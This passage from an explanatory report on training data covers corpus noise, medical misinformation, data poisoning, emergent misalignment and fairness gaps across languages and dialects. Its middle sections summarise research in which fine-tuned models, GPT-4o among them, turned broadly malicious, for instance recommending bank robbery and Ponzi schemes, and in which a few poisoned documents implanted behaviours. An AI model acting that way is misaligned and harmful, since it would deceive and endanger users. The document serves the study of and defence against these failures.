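Only Q and γ are new. Q is the quality of the text, from just above 0 to 1. In the experiments, it is the share of documents without added noise, so if 25% of documents have added noise, Q is 0.75. The constant γ sets how strongly a fall in quality raises the loss.

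The team trained models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4, the web corpus described earlier. They tested seven noise levels, damaging between 0% and 50% of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each damaged document with random ones. They ran each combination of noise level and corpus size three times, for a total of 63 training runs. They did another 63 runs on English-German translation, where they blanked out half the tokens in the damaged sentence pairs.

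The fitted γ was about 0.40 for ordinary text and 0.17 for translation. With the team's constants for ordinary text, the noise raises the loss by these amounts:

| Damaged documents | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| 25% | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.314 | 0.126 | 0.051 |

Training on 1 billion clean tokens gives a loss of about 3.83, and damaging a quarter of the documents raises it by only 1.3%. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models are robust to moderate corruption. They suggest that a damaged passage remains partly useful because language is redundant.

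They also conclude that the effective amount of text falls more slowly than its quality because γ is below 1, but this doesn't follow for ordinary text. In the formula, γ describes the effect on the loss, and the equivalent amount of clean text is D × Q^(γ/β). The fitted β for ordinary text is 0.396, so γ/β is about 1.01. A billion tokens with half the documents damaged are therefore worth about 496 million clean tokens, so the damaged half adds almost nothing and does almost no harm. That is plausible, because with half the tokens swapped, only about 3% of five-token stretches survive intact. In translation, γ/β is about 0.69, so a half-damaged corpus is worth about 62% of a clean one, and the damaged pairs seem to have kept some value.

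Noise does much more harm when there are few possible answers. Subramanyam and colleagues cite a standard result that if a share η of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, D examples are only as useful as D × (1 − 2η)² clean ones. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the set is only as useful as a clean set a quarter of its size, because each wrong label cancels a right one.

The experiments used only one model size per task, so they can't show whether noise harms larger models less. The paper's suggestion that cleaner text can make up for a smaller model comes from the formula and was not tested.

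### Adding junk to a corpus

Mohri and colleagues did vary model size, and they added two kinds of junk to their sample of 670 million tokens from the unfiltered web crawl. One was random text made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The other was extra web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the original sample. At the largest amount, only about a tenth of the corpus was intact.

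The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when the team added shuffled pages, no matter how many they added or how long the model trained. The model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages in every mix except the largest. It overtook the model trained on the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens, which means many passes over the same text. In the largest mix, its loss was still falling when the team stopped at 100 billion tokens, and they expect that it would have overtaken the other model there too. The gap caused by random text also shrank as models grew, and adding 20% random text slightly improved the results.

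Pages of shuffled words can help because they still show which words occur together. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large model can use this. A small model seems to confuse shuffled text with normal text.

The loss on the opening words of documents suggests that large models learn to handle shuffled and normal text separately. A 330-million-parameter model trained on the sample plus twice as much shuffled text had a lower average loss over whole documents than one trained on the sample alone, but this advantage disappeared on the first token. The model can't tell whether a document is shuffled until it has seen a few words, so it can't adjust its first prediction.

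Training on low-quality data uses computation even when it does no lasting harm. In short training runs, models trained on any of the mixes did worse than those trained on the original sample, which fits the earlier finding that filtering helps most when computation is limited.

### Junk that looks like useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li found much greater harm in the experiment described above, where junk cut a model's capacity for facts from useful biographies by up to a factor of 20. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, written in the same style as the useful ones, and was neither garbled nor false. Most of these people appeared less than once on average during training, so the model learned almost nothing about them, but predicting their details still slowed its learning of the useful facts.

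When the junk repeated facts about only 1,000 people, the model's capacity for useful facts did not fall. Repetitive junk is therefore less harmful than a constant stream of new, useless details, such as the serial numbers of random products.

With more training on the useful facts, the loss of capacity shrank to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.5 at 600. These figures are relative to a junk-free model that got only 100 exposures, so they understate the harm. Reaching 1,000 exposures with junk took 80 times as much training as the junk-free run and still did not fully restore capacity. With the source marker described earlier, the loss disappeared at 300 exposures.

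Mohri's random words are easy to tell apart from real text, while Allen-Zhu and Li's useless biographies look exactly like useful ones. This probably explains part of the difference in harm. The experiments also measured different abilities, and a model can predict ordinary text well while storing few rare facts. A developer who cares about such facts has good reason to keep information about each document's source in the corpus, even if the model is large enough to tolerate most noise.

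### How often web pages contradict known answers

Noise and junk mostly waste capacity and computation, but consistent falsehoods can change an answer. To estimate how common they are, Mohri and colleagues searched their web crawl for documents containing keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. They chose subjects with rare keywords, which make relevant documents easier to find. The table shows the average number of documents of each type per question:

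| Subject | Support the answer | Refute it | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting documents outnumber refuting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. The authors call this a very brief study, and its subjects probably make the web look more reliable than it is. Few people have a reason to spread false answers to exam questions about genetics, but many sell useless remedies or repeat political rumours. Most pages could also be wrong on particular questions, which an average would not show.

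The same voting model gives a condition for when filtering out falsehoods helps. Let p be the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, r the share of right text that a filter keeps, and w the share of wrong text it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on that question by:

−ln(p + (1 − p) × w/r)

Suppose a filter keeps 50% of right text and 10% of wrong text. If the pages are evenly split between right and wrong, the right answer's share rises from 50% to 83%, and the loss falls by 0.51. If the right answer's share starts at 92%, as the medical genetics counts imply, it rises to 98%, and the loss falls by only 0.06. A filter that keeps a larger share of wrong text than of right text makes the model worse.

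Ordinary quality filters may do little against falsehoods, because they score a page mainly by its style or subject. A false article in fluent, careful prose can look just like a true one, which makes w/r close to 1. Very strict filters may also remove nearly all the correct pages on a narrow question.

### Medical misinformation

False claims can make up a tiny part of a corpus but a large part of its text on one subject. Suppose text on a medical treatment makes up 0.002% of a corpus, and someone adds false articles about it amounting to another 0.001%. A third of the text on that treatment is now false.

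In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at the hospital system NYU Langone, and his colleagues trained models on text containing various small shares of medical misinformation. When the share was 0.001%, harmful answers increased by 4.8%, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The technology news site TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that level. That figure presumably includes mistakes the model would have made anyway, so the 4.8% increase is a better measure of the harm.

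TechSpot reports that the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the misinformation didn't cover. The voting model above doesn't predict this if the subjects are unrelated, so training on false medical claims may change how a model writes about medicine in general.

NYU Langone says that the most popular open medical benchmarks could not detect the affected models. One possible reason is that a benchmark score is an average over many questions, few of which touch on the false claims. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that benchmark results alone can't serve as a primary safety signal, and recommends checking what models write against medical knowledge bases.

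Oermann's team built a check of this kind. It compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from the affected models. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, which would also matter in a busy hospital.

A larger model and more text may not solve the problem. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents needed to implant a behaviour stays nearly constant as models grow from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

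### Bad advice that spreads beyond its subject

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, but wrong answers in them can affect a model's behavior well beyond the subject they cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

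In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 questions on other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

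Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every field tested, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obvious ones, so someone skimming a dataset could miss the more harmful errors. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and in models trained by reinforcement learning to give wrong answers.

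Wang and colleagues examined the models' internal activity and found a pattern that became more active in all the misaligned models. This pattern is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad car advice can make a villainous character more prominent because this helps the model predict that advice. The model then gives bad advice on other subjects too, as such a character would.

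The wrong answers in these experiments came from a model asked to write them, and real datasets are rarely so uniformly bad. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, the model became mildly misaligned and somewhat incoherent after a few training steps.

### How many bad examples it takes

The number of bad examples needed to misalign a model depends on how many good ones accompany them. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. They warn that these aren't lower limits. The internal pattern linked to misalignment was already more active when 5% of the training answers were wrong, although the model's test answers still looked normal.

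Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, started with datasets containing only bad examples and made them smaller. When they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples, or about 300, had a slightly larger effect than using the full set, while using 1% had little effect.

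Three hundred bad examples also make up 5% of Wang's set. Mixed with 5,700 good ones, they produced no visible misalignment. The two teams used different models and graders, but the contrast suggests that good examples counteract bad ones, so the share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number.

Some bad examples also do far more harm than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing the parameter changes it caused with changes that would make harmful answers more likely. Training on one 5% of the examples made up to 60% of answers misaligned, while training on another 5% made only about 20% misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the full set lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, even though fewer bad examples remained. Influence scores worked best for the model that produced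 them, so a developer can't fully rely on scores from a different model.

An ordinary harmfulness classifier may be good enough to find most of the bad examples in a mixed dataset. When half the advice in a dataset was good and half was deliberately bad, the classifier WildGuard rated a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time. Real errors are likely to be harder to spot than deliberately bad advice.

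*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of bad fine-tuning data. This is the opposite of Mohri's result for noise, where size helped. A larger model is better at finding patterns in its training data, including harmful ones.

### Preventing and reversing the spread

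The context of the bad examples can prevent misalignment from spreading. Paulo and colleagues note that models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts gave an innocent reason for the code by saying it was for teaching. Developers can also add good examples, or penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Paulo and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of such methods, which found that none fully prevented the spread while letting the model learn the narrow task.

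Reversing the misalignment takes little data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. After 35 steps of four secure code examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites later work that found several other quick ways to realign a model.

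Adjusting a model's internal activity, without retraining, has worked less well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method.

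Even retraining may not remove all of the original problem. In Wang's experiment, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from an unrelated field may therefore stop bad behaviour from spreading without correcting the original fault.

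## How do gaps and skews in the data affect fairness?

A model can serve some people badly even if every sentence in its training data is accurate. The data may contain too little writing in someone's language or dialect, so the model makes more mistakes for that person. It may also mention groups of people in proportions that don't match reality. Adding more text from the same sources helps with the shortage but doesn't correct the proportions.

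### Why a bigger sample doesn't correct a skew

Survey statisticians know this problem well. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split the error of a sample average into three factors:

sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers differ. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero because people's answers don't affect their chance of selection.

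Using survey data from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning that his supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. He then imagined a poll of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, with the same correlation. The random sample that would be equally accurate has a size of roughly:

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 400

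A correlation of 0.005 reflects a barely noticeable difference in response rates. If exactly half of all voters support a candidate, a correlation of that size means about 0.95% of supporters answer the poll, compared with about 1.05% of other voters. The poll then puts support at 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. A pollster who mistook the 2.3 million answers for a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 points.

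Doubling the number of answers doesn't help if the same kinds of people keep answering. With response rates of 1.9% and 2.1%, the poll still shows 47.5%, and the reported margin of error shrinks further around the wrong number. Meng calls this the big data paradox. If the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer were 0.05, a sample of half the US electorate, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

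Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains only people who answered. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about a very large international COVID-19 survey.

### What carries over to language models

Like a sample average, a pretrained model reflects the proportions in its data, so training on ten times as much text with the same skew makes it learn the same skewed proportions more precisely. Measuring the skew requires information from outside the corpus, such as employment statistics. When combining data sources, Meng recommends giving small, high-quality ones far more weight than their size suggests. Developers do something similar when they train on Wikipedia several times.

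The number 400 doesn't apply to web corpora. The web isn't a sample from any defined population of texts, so nobody can calculate f or an effective size for a corpus. The formula also assumes that the recorded answers are true, and web text often isn't true.

A more basic difference is that Meng's formula concerns averages over a whole population, and he left predictions about individuals to a later paper. A language model bases each prediction on the text in front of it. When that text is Welsh, the model relies heavily on what it learned from Welsh, so the amount of Welsh in the corpus matters more than its share. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes this sense of "representative" as a kind of coverage, meaning enough data to predict accurately for members of every relevant group. Scale does improve coverage. A language that makes up 0.01%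 of the text has 100 million tokens in a corpus of 1 trillion and 3 billion in a corpus of 30 trillion.

### How an average hides a badly served group

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average accuracy of 94.0% across 42 languages on Global MMLU, a translated and extended version of MMLU. A model that scored 95% in 41 of those languages and 53% in the other would have the same average.

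An average score hides a model's weakness on a group even more when few of the test questions cover that group. *ListQA* (2026) tests whether models can produce complete lists of facts, and 78% of its questions come from North American content. A model that scored 80 on those questions and 40 on the rest would average about 71.

The same arithmetic applies during training. Suppose English makes up 90% of a corpus and a smaller language 0.1%. Lowering the English loss by 0.01 lowers the average loss by 0.009. The smaller language's loss would have to fall by 9 to have the same effect, which is usually more than a partly trained model's entire loss on that language. So when parameters or training steps are limited, training uses them on patterns in the larger language. This trade-off eases as models grow and have spare capacity.

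### How much text each language has

Nearly half of web content is in English, 6% in Spanish, 5% in Japanese and 1.3% in Chinese, according to figures from the internet tracker W3Techs cited in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). W3Techs counts websites, so a site with ten pages counts as much as one with a million. Common Crawl's statistics have put Chinese at around 5% of pages in recent years. Neither count covers what people write inside apps, and Stan notes that WeChat and Douyin, two of the largest in China, don't share their data with outside developers.

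A language with a small share of the world's text can still have a lot of it. If 1.3% of the world's 60 trillion to 100 trillion distinct usable tokens (the estimate given earlier) were Chinese, that would be around a trillion tokens, and leading models do nearly as well in Chinese as in English. Text is much scarcer in languages such as Basque and Punjabi. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) identifies the languages of low- and middle-income countries as the most short of text online.

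### Accuracy by language in 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic published Global MMLU results for its own models and two competitors, with separate scores for 12 languages that have little text. These are some of them, as percentages of correct answers:

| Language | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| Average of 15 languages with the most text | 91.6 | 93.1 | 91.5 | 89.2 |
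| Average of 14 languages with less | 91.4 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 88.2 |
| Average of 12 languages with little | 87.4 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 79.2 |
| Swahili | 89.2 | 91.3 | 89.2 | 83.4 |
| Kyrgyz | 88.9 | 88.1 | 89.7 | 81.4 |
| Yoruba | 84.4 | 88.4 | 83.8 | 76.9 |
| Igbo | 82.9 | 89.3 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

The middle group, which includes Hindi, Bengali and Vietnamese, scores almost the same as the top group. Most of the shortfall is in the last group. Claude Opus 4.8 gets 17.1% of questions wrong in Igbo and 7.1% in English, so Igbo speakers get about 2.4 times as many wrong answers as English speakers.

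The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the models are weak in different languages. Gemini's lowest score is in Kyrgyz, where GPT-5.4 does better. The developers presumably had access to similar web pages, so differences in how they selected, weighted and supplemented the text probably matter as well.

Tokenisation also causes part of the disadvantage. Developers build a model's vocabulary from text that is mostly English, so words in other languages often break into many short pieces. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same passage could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Users of languages that need more tokens pay more for the same request and can fit less into a prompt. Token counts also overstate how much content a dataset holds in these languages.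 If a language needs three tokens for every one in English, a billion tokens of it hold only as much content as 333 million English ones. Larger vocabularies have helped. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a new vocabulary cut the tokens needed for a sample of Gujarati by a factor of 4.4.

Translated test questions can also make scores misleading. A clumsy translation can make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the model, and even a good one keeps the test's American focus. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), who built Global MMLU, found that 28% of MMLU questions need knowledge of a particular culture, and that about 85% of those that need geographical knowledge concern North America or Europe. A high score in Yoruba may therefore be poor evidence of the model's knowledge of Nigeria.

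INCLUDE avoids translation by drawing its questions from local school and professional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 87.6% on INCLUDE and 90.4% on Global MMLU, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 90.7% and 92.2%. These results rule out a large drop in performance on local material. The lower INCLUDE scores don't prove that the models' local knowledge is weaker, because the two benchmarks' questions differ in difficulty.

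These are all multiple-choice tests, and choosing an answer is easier than writing well. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests may not measure fluency, grammar and cultural awareness. TrainAI's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026) describes a test by linguists in 30 languages, with scores that low in some languages. TrainAI sells data services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding a problem.

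### Has the gap between languages narrowed?

The gap between English and languages such as Yoruba and Swahili has narrowed a lot on multiple-choice tests. An older edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's scores as a percentage of its English score, using MMLU questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Depending on the model, scores ranged from 52.7% to 80.3% for Yoruba and from 78.3% to 91.1% for Swahili. The May 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8 work out to 91% for Yoruba and 96% for Swahili. The two sets of questions aren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

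The average across all 42 languages has continued to rise in newer models, reaching 93.2% for Claude Mythos 5 in June, according to Anthropic, and 94.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

Some of the narrowing comes from the way the test works. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. An English score of 93% or 94% may therefore be close to the maximum, so scores in other languages can rise while the English score stays the same. The gap can also narrow because the English score falls. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the average gap shrank from 3.6 points to 2.6. About half of that change came from higher scores in the other languages, and the rest came from a drop in the English score from 93.4% to 92.9%.

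The gap is also much wider in cheaper models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 19.9 points lower in Igbo than in English, twice the gap of Claude Opus 4.8. The two models' English scores differ by only about one point, so anyone who chose between them on those scores alone would miss this disparity.

### Gaps by place

A model can also be less accurate about some countries than others even when every question is in English. WorldBench (Moayeri and colleagues, 2024) tested models on national statistics that the World Bank publishes for each country. *BRoverbs* (2025) summarises the results as showing notably higher error rates for lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. WorldBench itself reported that error rates for Sub-Saharan Africa were 1.5 times those for North America.

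Later tests showed the same pattern with other kinds of question. *TiEBe* (2025) used more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions over ten years, and found substantial regional gaps in every model tested. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), all the models were more accurate at fact-checking statements from the Global North than those from the Global South.

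Gaps between regions show less sign of closing than gaps between languages. In October 2026, *ListQA* still found the lowest scores on African and Asian content, across all model families and sizes. The paper takes this as evidence that training corpora underrepresent those continents. That is plausible, since recall depends strongly on how often a topic appears in the training data, but nobody counted the documents about each continent. Models also did as well on South American content as on North American and European content, which a simple ranking by wealth or volume of text wouldn't predict.

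Progress on languages may have come partly from transfer. A model that has learned chemistry in English can apply it in Swahili once it knows enough Swahili. But transfer can't supply local facts that are missing from the training data, such as the name of a district governor in Chad.

### Gaps by dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested how models judge speakers of African American English. They gave models short texts in that dialect or in standardised American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writer. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standardised American English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% and 22.8%,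 respectively. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

The same models used mostly positive words when asked about African Americans by name. Larger models and models trained on human feedback described them more positively, but were no less prejudiced against the dialect. Testing the models only with questions that name a group would therefore have missed this prejudice.

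Newer work suggests that the effect isn't limited to one dialect or one generation of models. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found negative associations with dialect speakers in every model they tested. When Lin and colleagues (2024) rewrote more than 1,200 reasoning problems in African American English, almost all the models they tested answered less accurately. Anthropic's multilingual results cover languages, not dialects, so they don't show whether the leading models of 2026 have improved.

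### From corpus to stereotype

Researchers need access to the training data to show that a stereotype comes from it. For *Cross-Care*, a study of diseases and demographic groups, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) used the Pile, a public corpus. They counted how often disease names appeared near words for each group. They then compared these counts with disease rates in the United States and with the probabilities that models gave to sentences linking a disease to a group. The models' rankings of the groups matched the real rates poorly. Later training on human preferences did little to improve the match or to make the rankings consistent between English and other languages.

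Counting how often a group is mentioned near a disease name is a crude measure, since a sentence may mention a group only to say that it is rarely affected. A mismatch with reality can arise because writers discuss some diseases more in some groups than in others, because researchers study some groups more, or because a small model learns the link between group and disease badly.

A model's output can also be more skewed than its corpus. In the earlier example, "The nurse said that" continues with "she" 90% of the time. A program that samples from the model's probabilities will write "she" at that rate, but one that always picks the most likely word will write it every time. Many systems use a setting between these two. A common one squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the rate to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%. Comparing a corpus with finished text therefore doesn't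 separate the effect of the data from the effect of this setting.

Retraining a model on altered data gives better evidence of cause. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this with *Pythia*, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping on standard tests, most clearly at 6.9 billion parameters, the largest size tested. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), Qian, Ross and colleagues changed the gender, race or age of people mentioned throughout a corpus. A model trained on the altered text was typically less biased and did no worse on ordinary language tasks.

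These edits work because swapping "he" for "she" usually leaves a sentence true, but swapping the groups in a medical article can make it false. Simple substitutions also can't remove judgements about a dialect, because dialects differ in grammar.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change which of a model's learned associations appear in its answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with US opinion polls. Models with only pretraining gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models fine-tuned on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. One fine-tuned model gave President Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, so it had replaced a range of opinions with the most common opinion in one group.

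The people who rate answers are a small and unusual sample. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Meng's argument applies to them, because collecting more ratings from the same people gives a more precise estimate of their average preference without making that preference more typical. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that this stage of training widened performance differences between English dialects but improved performance in several other languages.

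Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They swapped the fine-tuning datasets of two pretrained models, then measured more than 30 biases in reasoning, such as giving too much weight to the first number mentioned. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. These biases are errors of judgement, so the result may not apply to social stereotypes. It does agree with Hofmann's finding that human feedback improved models' explicit statements about a group but didn't change the underlying associations.

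### Whose writing the filters remove

Some gaps in a corpus come from cleaning it. The makers of C4, the web corpus described earlier, deleted every page that contained any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, used a classifier to guess the dialect of each page. The word list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. At the rate for African American English, a dialect that began with 1% of the text would end with about 0.6%. The list also removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people, because words for sexual orientation often appear on pornographic sites.

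Quality classifiers have a similar effect without using a word list. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores had little to do with whether a news source was factual or whether a book had won a literary prize.

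Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this to adults in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million web pages on which site owners describe themselves, noted the owners' stated jobs, interests and locations, and ran ten common filters on the pages. Some quality filters selected mainly for topic, so they favoured people in certain occupations. Language filters also missed English pages from some parts of the world, so a developer who wants only English may lose some of the English written outside Britain and North America.

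These studies measure what a filter removes, not what a model trained on the filtered data gets wrong. Nobody has yet trained a large model with and without each filter and compared the errors for the groups involved.

### Toxic text in pretraining

The obvious reason for such filters is to keep models from producing toxic text, meaning insults, threats and slurs. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* and found that removing toxic text from the training data made a model less likely to produce it, but also worse at recognising it. This matters for fairness because a moderation tool can't protect people from insults it doesn't recognise.

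Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. But they also developed a clearer internal pattern for toxicity, more separate from other subjects, so the team could suppress it while the model was writing with less damage to everything else. After this correction, models trained with about 10% 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on clean text and corrected in the same way.

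The experiment covers only small models, and adding 4chan text is an odd way to make training data more representative. A developer who skips the correction, or releases a model that others can modify, gets the added toxicity without the benefit. Still, the experiment weakens the case for filtering with blunt word lists, because the harm they prevent may be easier to correct later than the loss of a dialect.

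### Giving smaller languages more of the training text

The simplest remedy for a shortage is to train on the scarce text more often, which leaves less of the training run for everything else. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of the exchange. Suppose 99% of a model's users write in one language and 1% in another, and the developer can train on 1 trillion tokens. Treating the languages as if the model learned nothing about one from the other, the extra loss from limited text, B/D^β, comes to:

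| Share of training text in the smaller language | Extra loss, larger language | Extra loss, smaller language | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.085 | 0.458 | 0.0891 |
| 3.3% | 0.086 | 0.295 | 0.0882 |
| 10% | 0.088 | 0.197 | 0.0895 |
| 50% | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.1096 |

Returns to additional data diminish so quickly that shifting a little of the training data to the smaller language barely affects the larger one. Raising the smaller language's share of the data from 1% to 10% more than halves its extra loss and raises the larger language's by 0.003. The average loss across users is lowest when the share is 3.3%, so even a developer who cares only about the average user should give the smaller language about three times its share of users.

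But the smaller language may not have 100 billion tokens. If it has 10 billion, the developer can use them ten times, which is equivalent to about 78 billion fresh tokens by the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. The extra loss is then 0.216 instead of 0.197. Large models tolerate fewer repeats than that formula implies, so the actual loss would probably be higher.

Performance also falls further as more languages share the training text. Giving 40 small languages 2% each would leave the largest with 20% of the text and raise its extra loss from 0.085 to 0.153. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) found this effect with an early multilingual model of fixed size. When they increased the number of languages from 7 to 100, average accuracy on a reasoning test fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. They called this problem the curse of multilinguality.

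A model can cover more languages without losing performance if it is bigger and trained on more text. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) fitted a scaling law to 774 multilingual training runs. They estimate that doubling the number of languages while maintaining performance takes 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text, which nearly doubles the computation. Each language then needs only 83% as much text as before, because the model transfers some of what it learns between languages.

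### Collecting new text and cleaning it by language

Several governments now pay for new text, which avoids repeating existing text in training. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration published a draft plan for validated training datasets by 2028. The plan covers scientific research, manufacturing, farming, finance, healthcare and other sectors (Jiang, 2026, *The world faces an AI data crunch*). It should help with specialised industrial uses, but would add little of the everyday Chinese writing that app companies don't share. Stan also reports that Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their work.

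Much of a national corpus may have to come from sources other than local writing. Sangraha, a collection for 22 Indian languages that the research group AI4Bharat released in 2024, holds 251 billion tokens. About 64 billion come from sources that people had checked, and some 162 billion are machine translations or conversions from one script to another. Swiss public universities trained Apertus, a 2025 model, on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English.

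Cleaning data needs as much attention as collecting it. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had speakers read samples from 205 sets of web text, each supposedly in one language. At least 15 sets contained no usable text, often because software had misidentified the language. In many others, fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Giving such a set extra weight in training would make a model worse.

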